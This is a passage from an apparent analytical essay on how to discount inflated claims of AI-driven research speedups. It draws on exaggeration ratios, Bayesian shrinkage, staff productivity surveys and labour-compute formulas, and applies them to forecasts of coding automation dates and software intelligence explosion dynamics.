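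The ratio depends on the study's power, which is its chance of getting a significant result. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but when the true effect is no larger than the study's standard error, the power is 17% and the ratio is about 2.5. Suppose a training method has a true speedup of 1.05 and each research group's test has a standard error of 0.05. If only significant results are published, the published speedups will average about 1.13, even though every group measured honestly against a fair baseline.

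Gelman and Carlin say the guess at the true effect must come from outside the study. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. Other research had found that known influences on the sex of babies rarely shift the proportion of girls by more than 2 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average.

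The exaggeration ratio has critics, including one of its inventors. Gelman (2016) wrote that he would not typically use these tools because he does not want to summarize evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025) found that surprising, given how firmly the paper recommends them. The criticism doesn't affect the formula for w, which doesn't use a significance threshold.

van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimated the exaggeration across 23,551 medical trials. They divided each trial's result by its standard error. Across all the trials, the spread of that ratio is the spread of the true effects plus a known amount of noise, so removing the noise shows what true effects are typically like. The collection of trials thus supplies its own prior.

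The median trial had a power of only 13%. Reported effects were about 50% too large on average for results with p-values from 0.001 to 0.05, while the median exaggeration was 16% for those with p-values below 0.001. A follow-up, *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, used the grouping of trials by medical question and again found considerable overoptimism among the significant ones.

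These figures account only for noise. The method assumes each trial is free of systematic bias, so a discount of a third taken from medicine would not also correct for a weak baseline. Machine learning also lacks the data to build a prior this way, which would take hundreds of claims with standard errors. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *The worst of both worlds* that researchers in the field often evaluate models without acknowledging sources of error. They argue that readers should discount claims once a field's systemic problems are known, especially claims that outsiders cannot reproduce.

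GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, has used the same reasoning where data are scarce. Its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of a beer-ranking website that treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Charities have no count of reviews, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out the general version. His result averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which is equivalent to the formula for w.

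GiveWell also described what happens when uncertainty grows in proportion to the claim. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of 1 that could easily be wrong by 1 gives an estimate of 0.5. A claim of 10 that could easily be wrong by 10 gives only 0.1. An enormous claim with little evidence should therefore move a forecast less than a modest one. But GiveWell warned that people rarely make such adjustments well with an explicit formula, because they can't justify the prior. Nobody knew whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities. Forecasters face the same problem when they decide whether to judge a new optimizer against other optimizers, all training methods or all of machine learning.

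GiveWell later applied this to deworming. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes by about 0.109 on a log scale. GiveWell had expected an effect of about 0.01 and settled on 0.014, keeping 13% of the measured effect. Its method was informal, but those figures imply a weight w of only about 4% on the trial's result. The 13% can't be reused for AI research because it depends on GiveWell's prior. With the same weight and a prior of 0.05, GiveWell would have kept 48%.

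### Starting ranges for each kind of claim

A forecaster who can't fill in every term of the formula can start with one of the ranges below for the retained share and raise the claimed speedup to the power of that share. Each range replaces the whole calculation, including the adjustment toward a prior.

| Claim | Retained share | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, baseline with copied or shared settings | 10–50% | 2 becomes 1.1–1.4 | Optimizer retests up to about a billion parameters; judgement beyond that |
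| Training method, baseline tuned separately | 70–100% | 1.4 becomes 1.3–1.4 | One clear case; mostly judgement |
| AI-found speedup over a benchmark's reference program | 0–65% | 3 becomes 1–2 | A few retests; mostly judgement |
| AI-found saving in a company's running systems | 90–100% | A 1% saving stays about 1% | Judgement |
| Staff estimates of speed | 30–65% | 4 becomes 1.5–2.5 | One survey; judgement for labs |
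| Staff estimates of value | 40–100% | 2 becomes 1.3–2 | One trial; mostly judgement |
| Lines of code per person | 25–50% | 8 becomes 1.7–2.8 | One model with several corrections; judgement |
| Experiments on tasks that volunteers chose | 100% or more | 1.04 becomes 1.04 or higher | Known direction of bias; size is judgement |
| A lab's overall progress against its own past | 75–100% | 1.9 becomes 1.6–1.9 | Alternative fits to one lab's data; judgement |

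For training methods, the low end reflects Wen and colleagues' result at their largest size (14%) and Xin's Muon variant (7%), and the high end reflects Qiu and colleagues' 49%. These retests mostly concern claimed speedups near 2, so the share can mislead for much larger or smaller claims. A badly tuned baseline adds the same bias whatever the size of the claim. A claimed speedup of 1.2 over such a baseline could easily come entirely from tuning. Tuning AdamW gained at most about a factor of two, so it could explain only half of a claimed speedup of 4 on a log scale. For claims far from 2, subtracting the bias is better than using the share.

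The separately tuned row is based on SOAP, which kept about 78% of its gain. The upper end could exceed 100% if whoever ran the comparison put less work into tuning the new method than the old one.

The range for AI-found speedups is wide because the claims vary widely. Sakana's system kept 35% of its average speedup after flawed tasks were excluded, and Claude Mythos Preview kept 65% of its speedup on Anthropic's code test when compared with skilled people. The range stops at zero because an engineer can always keep the old program if the new one is slower. Checking how a speedup was scored and what baseline it was compared with will usually narrow the range more than any further statistics. A saving in a company's own systems already has a strong baseline, so it needs almost no discount.

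The range for overall progress covers plausible central estimates, and the true value could fall outside it. Its low end comes from dprkay's fit, which allows for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. METR's staff would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3, which correspond to retained shares of 41% and 171%. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may be different for messier work. Estimating how much of the progress is due to AI is a separate step, because it doesn't correct an exaggeration.

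### A self-reported figure, step by step

The forecaster wants to estimate the labour uplift. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, its research staff thought AI made them 4 times as productive, which is a natural log of 1.386.

People misjudge their own gains, and in METR's 2025 trial this bias was ln(1.25/0.84), or 0.40. They also count work they would never have done by hand. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median speed gain of 3 exceeded the median value gains by 0.41 to 0.76 on a log scale, with a midpoint of about 0.58. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff left such work out, as the poll asked, so subtracting half of the midpoint, 0.29, is a compromise. The corrected figure is 1.386 − 0.40 − 0.29 = 0.696, or almost exactly 2-fold.

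The prior should come from something other than staff surveys, which are likely to share the same biases. METR's late-2025 experiment measured a speedup of 1.22 for returning developers. It missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and Anthropic's staff had better models by March, so a prior of 1.5 (0.405 on a log scale) with a standard deviation of 0.3 seems reasonable.

The error is large. The misjudgement figure comes from a single trial with older tools, which justifies a standard deviation of 0.3. Allowing 0.2 for the uncounted work and 0.1 for noise among the 130 respondents brings the error variance to 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. The weight is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.14), or 0.39, and

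estimate = 0.405 + 0.39 × (0.696 − 0.405) = 0.518

which is a labour uplift of about 1.7, with a two-in-three chance of being between 1.3 and 2.1. If the staff really did leave out the extra work, the estimate rises to 1.9. If they ignored that instruction completely, it falls to 1.5. These results sit in the lower part of the 1.5 to 2.5 that the survey and the code counts together supported, because this calculation leaves out the code counts. Kwa's estimate from code could enter as a second measurement, with its own bias and error.

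The method becomes less reliable for larger figures. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now give an uplift of about 12 for the newest internal models. Subtracting the same 0.69 from the logarithm of 12 would leave an uplift of 6, but keeping 30% to 65% of the logarithm leaves only 2.1 to 5. The percentage range is the safer guide here because the gap between speed and value widens as AI improves, so a bias measured at a reported gain of 3 is too small for a reported gain of 12.

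Better surveys would reduce the error more than better arithmetic would. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff instead of the staff about themselves. It also asked people how much they would pay to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary, which is consistent with a large gain in value. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because answers varied enormously and partly because employers get most of the benefit. Chan and colleagues propose that companies run both staff surveys and randomized comparisons of people working with and without AI. A lab that did both with the same staff would provide only the second direct measurement of how far people misjudge their gains.

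### Whether academic results apply to labs

Someone who works at a lab could reasonably object that retests of academic papers are weak evidence about the gains labs find internally. An academic needs to beat the baseline to get a paper accepted, and seldom suffers if the method fails elsewhere. But a lab that misjudges a method ends up with a worse model after an extremely expensive training run. It therefore has good reason to tune its existing recipe properly, test new ideas on small models, repeat the tests on larger ones and keep only what still works.

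The statistics partly support the objection. Selection inflates reported gains only slightly when tests are precise, and a lab can afford more precise tests than a university group. If the lab's tests have 80% power, Gelman and Carlin's exaggeration ratio is 1.12, so the true gain is typically about 89% of the reported one.

A lab can keep what works by knowing only whether each change helps, but a forecaster needs to know how much it helps, which is harder. In van Zwet and colleagues' medical data, results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 had the right direction 95% of the time, yet half of them overstated the effect by at least 56%. A lab with tests of that quality would usually choose changes that help, but would tend to overestimate how much they help.

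Selecting the changes that test best inflates the reported gains, even if nobody means to exaggerate. Suppose the changes a lab tries have true gains that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1%, and that its small-scale tests have an error of 1%. The weight w is then 0.5, so a change that gained 2% in the test will gain 1% on average in use. Retesting on a larger model removes this bias if the lab reports the new result and did not use it to choose the change. More precise tests also reduce the bias, and an error of 0.3% would raise w to 0.92.

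Honest mistakes can also weaken a baseline, as the bug in DeepSpeed's gradient code did. A lab may be more careful than most users of a free library, but it can't tune its old recipe at the size of its largest model each time somebody proposes a new one, because it would have to pay for its most expensive run twice.

The objection also concerns what labs believe, which outsiders can judge only from what labs publish. A company chooses which of its gains to announce, and it doesn't always favour large numbers. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report made the speedup sound smaller than the private version did.

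Testing at rising scale doesn't apply to staff surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A company's strong interest in the truth doesn't by itself make its staff better at estimating what they would get done without AI.

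The objection therefore holds for only some claims. If a lab has compared a training method with its own production recipe at several model sizes, a forecaster could set the bias near zero and use a weight of 0.8 to 0.9. A reported speedup of 1.25 would then become about 1.2. Productivity figures from the same lab should get the full correction. These weights are judgement calls, and a lab could replace them with evidence by publishing the predicted and actual full-scale gains for each change it adopted.

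### Mistakes in applying the discount

The easiest mistake is to discount twice for the same fault. In the worked example, tuning the baseline had already cut the claimed speedup from 2 to 1.25. A forecaster who then applied a typical retained share of 32% for untuned baselines would get 1.07, which is too low because it discounts for poor tuning again. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues' speedup of 1.7 already includes METR's judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of it again, on a log scale, would wrongly reduce it to 1.5.

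People sometimes correct their own answers before reporting them. METR leans weakly toward this explanation for its employees' low answers, because the employees knew about the 2025 trial. If the explanation is right, subtracting the trial's 0.40 from their answers would correct the same error twice.

Two large discounts can still both be right if they correct different faults. GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017) is about how far the Kenyan deworming trial applies elsewhere. At that time, GiveWell had divided the measured benefit by ten because children today carry fewer worms, and by ten again on more subjective grounds. The first cut would be needed even if the trial were flawless, because children with fewer worms benefit less. To check whether two discounts overlap, the forecaster can imagine repairing one fault and ask whether the other would remain. A weak baseline and a lucky seed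 pass this test, but a general discount "for hype" usually fails it because the forecaster can't say which fault it corrects.

Faults in individual papers are also no reason to discount an aggregate trend. If half of all published training methods are worthless, a lab that tries them gets nothing from that half, and its models' scores already reflect this. Applying the 32% share to the AI-driven speedup of 1.7 would wrongly cut it to 1.2, since nobody obtained the 1.7 by adding up claims from optimizer papers. Only the trend's own faults, such as one-off jumps and an unusually slow baseline period, should reduce it. Faults in individual papers do matter if a forecaster estimates yearly progress by multiplying published gains together.

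Finally, forecasters who expect hype tend to overlook corrections that raise the estimate, which enter the formula as negative biases. The new recruits in METR's late-2025 experiment took 4% less time with AI, a log speedup of 0.04. If that estimate was 0.15 too low (a guess) because developers held back some tasks, the corrected figure would be 0.19, or a speedup of 1.21. The 4% result was not statistically significant, but that is a poor reason to treat it as zero, because nonsignificant results often correspond to important effects, as van Zwet and colleagues point out.

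Old figures also need an upward correction if the models have improved since. Respondents to METR's survey estimated their gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. If they overestimate by a constant factor, that factor cancels when one figure is divided by another. Over nine months, the past rate of growth would add 0.32 to a log uplift, and the slower rate they expected would add 0.17. A labour uplift of 1.7 in March 2026 would then be 2.0 to 2.3 by December for workers like these, and possibly more at a lab whose staff get new models months before others.

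## Putting the discounted speedup into a takeoff forecast

Forecasters have to convert a corrected labour uplift into a progress speedup before using it, and forecast dates can be very sensitive to the uplift. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to automate coding at a leading lab in about four years. He wrote for Redwood Research that he would cut that to about 1.3 years if Anthropic's staff were really working four times as fast at everything. Most of the change would come from learning that current systems were closer to full automation than he had thought, and little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

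### From labour uplift to progress speedup

Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also used, combines labour with experiment compute:

speedup of algorithmic progress = labour uplift^0.55 × compute ratio^0.45

The compute ratio is the lab's experiment compute divided by what it would have had without AI's help. If that ratio is 1, a labour uplift of 2 makes algorithmic progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs, so

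progress speedup = 2/3 × speedup of algorithmic progress + 1/3

| Labour uplift | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 2.70 |

The labour uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 that seemed reasonable for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 becomes a progress speedup of only 1.17 to 1.44.

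The last two columns are easy to confuse. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy covers the overall pace of progress, and by Greenblatt's formula, doubling that pace takes a labour uplift of about 5.3. Kwa calculates that a 2-fold speedup takes an uplift of 3.52 and compares this with Anthropic's threshold, but that uplift doubles only algorithmic progress.

The exponents are uncertain too. Greenblatt finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and with those an uplift of 4 gives a progress speedup of 1.34 to 2.09. That range is wider than the difference between uplifts of 2 and 4 at the central exponent. Anthropic appears to have used a much more conservative conversion in April, when it estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, ten times what its staff reported. Even with an exponent of 0.3, an uplift of 40 would make progress 2.35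 times as fast.

The formula also assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for scarce chips. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Replacing Greenblatt's formula with 1 / (0.55/labour uplift + 0.45) models a stronger bottleneck by making labour a poor substitute for compute. An uplift of 2 then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.38 instead of 1.46, but an uplift of 10 gives 1.98 instead of 3.55, and no uplift, however large, gives more than 2.22. The choice of formula therefore matters little when estimating today's pace from a modest uplift, but it dominates any forecast of what happens near full automation.

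The calculation excludes ordinary compute growth because the baseline already includes it. Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year under Greenblatt's formula, but labs needed growing inputs just to maintain their old pace.

### From measured progress back to labour

Cotra converted in the other direction, from METR's finding of a doubling to a labour uplift of 4 to 9, or about 10 after allowing for the loss of easy ideas. The result depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires algorithmic progress to go 2.5 times as fast if algorithms account for two-thirds of the total, or 3 times as fast if they account for half.

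With Greenblatt's constants, the 1.7-fold speedup that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI requires algorithmic progress to be (1.7 − 1/3) / (2/3), or 2.05, times as fast. That takes a labour uplift of 3.7, much lower than Cotra's 10. Most of the difference comes from starting at 1.7 instead of 2 and from ignoring that easy ideas run out. The two calculations are defensible separately but not combined. Entering Cotra's 10 into Greenblatt's formula gives a progress speedup of 2.7, well above the doubling that Cotra started from, because the formula deliberately ignores diminishing returns.

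Errors grow when a forecaster infers the labour uplift from the progress speedup. Cutting the progress speedup from 2 to 1.4 reduces the implied labour uplift from 5.3 to 2.35. Errors shrink in the other direction, so halving a labour uplift of 4 only lowers the progress speedup from 1.76 to 1.31. A forecaster who has evidence about overall progress should therefore use it directly and treat the implied labour uplift as a check.

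METR's estimate for all developers' models was 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a log scale, the progress speedup due to AI is 1.31. The implied labour uplift is then 2.0, which is in the middle of the range from surveys and code counts.

### What a discount does to dates

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple model of when AI will automate coding. Their milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that coding uplift minus one, which is the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. If it doubles every T months,

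months to milestone = T × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) would double every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder milestone would be reached at an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

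If a discount multiplies the current gain by d, the date becomes later by T × log₂(1/d), whatever the milestone. Halving the gain delays the date by one doubling time, so an uplift of 1.5 instead of 2 moves it from May to October 2028. Even cutting the gain to a tenth, which leaves an uplift of 1.1, delays the date only until October 2029.

An error in the doubling time can matter more. With an uplift of 2, the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027 if the gain doubles every 3.5 months, and in early 2029 if it doubles every 7 months. The August estimate of 5 months was partly a judgement call. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain grew 12-fold and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly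 in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. If Mythos was the start of a faster trend rather than a temporary deviation, the first adjustment may have been too large.

The August post argues that exaggeration in the surveys hardly affects the doubling time unless the exaggeration has been growing. That is correct if staff always overstate their gain by the same factor, because the factor cancels, but it does not cancel with a fixed retained share. Suppose staff report an uplift of 4, the true uplift is 2, the reported gain doubles every five months, and the milestone requires a true uplift of 20.

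| Relation between reported and true uplift | Reported uplift at the milestone | Months to milestone |
|---|---|---|
| The report is accurate after all (true uplift is 4) | 20 | 13 |
| Reported uplift is always twice the true uplift | 40 | 19 |
| Reported gain is always three times the true gain | 58 | 21 |
| Retained share is always 50% | 400 | 35 |

The last three rows have the same figure for today, but their milestone dates differ by up to 17 months. A constant retained share implies that staff overstate their uplift by a factor of 2 now and by a factor of 20 at the milestone. It is plausible that the exaggeration grows somewhat, because people use better models for more work that they would never have done by hand. But nobody has measured how fast it grows, and a factor of 20 is an extreme assumption. It is safer to use the retained share once, to correct today's figure, and then extrapolate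 it with several doubling times.

The exaggeration may already have grown between the two surveys. If the first survey was accurate and the true uplift in the second was 2 instead of 4, the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 1 in seven months. That means it doubled every 3.5 months instead of every two, before any adjustment for Mythos.

If the discount grows with model size, real algorithmic progress can slow even while published gains stay the same. Suppose published gains in training efficiency are threefold a year. With a retained share of 50%, measured on a log scale, the real gain is 1.73-fold a year. If the share falls to 40% and then 30% as models grow, the real gain falls to 1.55-fold and then 1.39-fold. Early optimizer retests suggested such a decline for Muon, but later ones with better scaling rules did not, so a forecaster should not assume one by default.

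### Whether automated research speeds itself up

These extrapolations can give a date for automation, but takeoff speed also depends on how fast software improves afterwards. Once research is fully automated, better software gives a lab more research labour, which produces still better software. Whether this loop speeds up without extra chips depends on the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

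Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort per month. The next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 2, each takes 71% as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long, so progress keeps slowing.

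A simple way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a log scale. In an invented example where efficiency tripled each year while effort grew 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency would take 11% less time than the last. If only 70% of the measured efficiency growth was real, r falls to 0.84, and each doubling would take 14% longer than the last. If less than 83% was real, r would be below 1, and the estimate would change from self-acceleration to slowdown.

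Real estimates are close enough to 1 for such corrections to matter. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all put substantial probability on values above 1, but their uncertainty ranges also include values below 1. The post describes the data as weak and recommends targeted experiments.

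The retained shares from optimizer papers can't supply the 70% in the example, because estimates of r are based on the progress of whole fields, not on multiplying published gains together. Whole-field measures have faults too. One concern is that some algorithms help only, or mostly, at larger scale. Measured software progress would then include improvements that labs could not have made without more chips, and r would be too high for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips.

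Lowering r for overstated progress corrects only one of several errors, and other corrections could raise it. Many estimates assume that software progress was constant, so they may miss a recent acceleration. Measures of effort that count a lab's own staff and chips also leave out ideas from universities and other companies. The estimate of r is too low if this missing effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and too high if it grew faster.

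Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each. The first is how much research labour a more capable model provides. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before. The second is how much extra labour helps when compute is limited. Davidson takes the doubling of progress as evidence against the strictest bottleneck views, but thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. The third is how much capability a given research effort produces. Reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier, which slightly strengthens this link.

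The argument about the second link relies on labour having accelerated while compute did not. If Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew faster, the doubling is weaker evidence that labour alone can drive progress.

Davidson also points out that someone who accepts that progress has sped up, but doubts that AI caused most of the speedup, must attribute more of it to something else. If the same research effort produced more progress than expected, that is evidence for a higher r. Attributing less of the acceleration to AI therefore makes automation look further away but can make self-acceleration afterwards look more likely. Only a discount on the measured acceleration itself, for instance because part of it was a one-off jump, weakens the case for both early automation and later self-acceleration.

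*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, studies the loop in more detail. It examines two obstacles, limited compute for experiments and training runs that can take months for each new generation of models. It concludes that both would slow progress but that labs might work around them, for example by using more efficient algorithms to shorten experiments and training runs. The AI Futures Project added training time to its own model in August, which made its predicted takeoffs somewhat slower.

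Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, so the forecast again depends on the baseline. Three years of progress at Anthropic's old pace equals a year and a half at twice that pace.

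Progress could still be fast if r is low. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the pace never increases further.

### Which forecasts a discount would move

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They calculated that a speedup of 1.7 put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then combined several methods, which need different corrections.

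| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher | Effect of a lower speedup |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 (median) | Later |
| Research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | Later only if the measured pace is too high |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Earlier or later, depending on which figures fall |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Depends mainly on r |
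| Automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 | None directly |
| Staff-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Later |

The February date depends most directly on the November speedup estimate of 1.7. Keeping only the runs that match this estimate treats it as nearly exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in the typical run that reached 1.7. Lowering the November figure while leaving May at 1.2 therefore moves the dates later for two reasons, since it lowers both the starting point and the growth rate.

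Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Its extrapolation uses the observed pace of progress, whatever caused it, so reducing AI's share from 80% to 44% would not change the forecast date, but a slower pace would delay it. The forecast dates of July and September 2027 were about eight and ten months away. If they assume twice the old pace and the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, the same progress takes 11 to 14 months, and the dates become roughly October 2027 and January 2028.

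A discount can bring a forecast date forward, as the method based on uplift per ECI point shows. If the uplift that staff reported over the past year is accurate, the method forecasts December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speedup has happened since, it forecasts July 2027. The second date is earlier because discounting only the old figures makes recent growth look steeper, and this outweighs the lower starting point.

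Under the delay formula, halving the self-reported gain moves the forecast from mid-2028 to late 2028 if the gain still doubles every five months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too high, but they also think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious.

The automation levels describe what share of research tasks AI performs and how much human help it gets. They don't depend on a speedup estimate, but they can still be wrong, for example if staff classify tasks too generously. Davidson's toy model assumes that the loop accelerates by itself, so a lower r mainly reduces the chance that the model applies.

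Five of the six methods give dates in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. In August, Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods, based on coding uplift, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, "gave basically the same answer, independently". But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that existing views could have influenced those choices. Three months later, the same group's forecasts moved sharply.

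A forecaster should therefore move each date only for errors that affect that date's inputs, and widen the range for errors the dates share. Shifting every date by a standard percentage would be wrong for at least the automation levels, and possibly in the wrong direction for uplift per ECI point.

### The record of cautious forecasts

METR's estimate was higher than the cautious forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, a speedup of 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, and Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its speedup at 1.5 or more in documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. On that comparison, Anthropic's figure was closer to METR's estimate than the outsiders' cautious forecasts were.

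The cautious forecasts may still turn out to be right. If AI accounts for 80% of an overall speedup of 1.3, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, then AI's contribution is 1.23, which is inside Greenblatt's range. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, AI's contribution is 1.31, just outside the range. So the record contains one probable miss, based on an uncertain measurement.

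A forecaster can treat the cautious forecasts as a prior and combine them with METR's estimate using the weight w from the discount calculation. Suppose the prior has a median speedup of 1.25 and gives a 4% chance to 1.7 or more. On a natural-log scale, its mean is 0.22 and its standard deviation is about 0.18. METR's estimate is 0.53 on the same scale, with an error of perhaps 0.22 after allowing for doubt about AI's share. The weight w on METR's estimate is then 0.40, and the combined estimate is a speedup of about 1.4.

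But the result was so unlikely under the prior that it is also a reason to doubt the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the weight to 0.73 and the estimate to about 1.56. The higher estimate seems more reasonable, because the narrow prior relies on the AI Futures Project's forecast, and the project itself now thinks its model was wrong, though it has not established why.

Underestimating growth could have caused the miss even if the earlier discounts were correct. Take a labour uplift of 1.7 in March 2026, which is less than half of what Anthropic's staff reported on a log scale. Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute on its old trend, gives very different results for October depending on how quickly the gain grew:

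| Doubling time of the gain | Labour uplift in October | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.7 | 1.23 |
| 5 months | 2.8 | 1.52 |
| 3.5 months | 3.8 | 1.72 |
| 2 months | 8.9 | 2.55 |

With no growth, the result is in Greenblatt's range. With the 3.5-month doubling time from the adjusted surveys, it matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues took from METR. The match is partly luck, since those surveys were about coding and the exponent could easily be different. Still, a large discount on the March survey is compatible with a large speedup in October. A forecaster can reasonably discount the level of a self-report, but needs separate evidence to assume that the level will stay low.

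Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found progress well behind the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. An earlier model had put the arrival of a superhuman coder at December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for errors nobody had thought of. In August 2026, he still considered the later date more accurate.

During 2026 the revisions went the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence. Lifland's median in August was still January 2030, so two forecasters using the same model disagreed by more than two years.

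The August comparison with *AI 2027* put progress at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. AI's uplift to research was far behind most of the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the scenario's starting point. By November they thought AI's contribution was ahead of the scenario. Three months of faster research can't explain that whole reversal, and much of it came from METR's new measurement. Anyone who had slowed the scenario's uplift to match the August comparison would have extrapolated a measurement error as well as a real delay.
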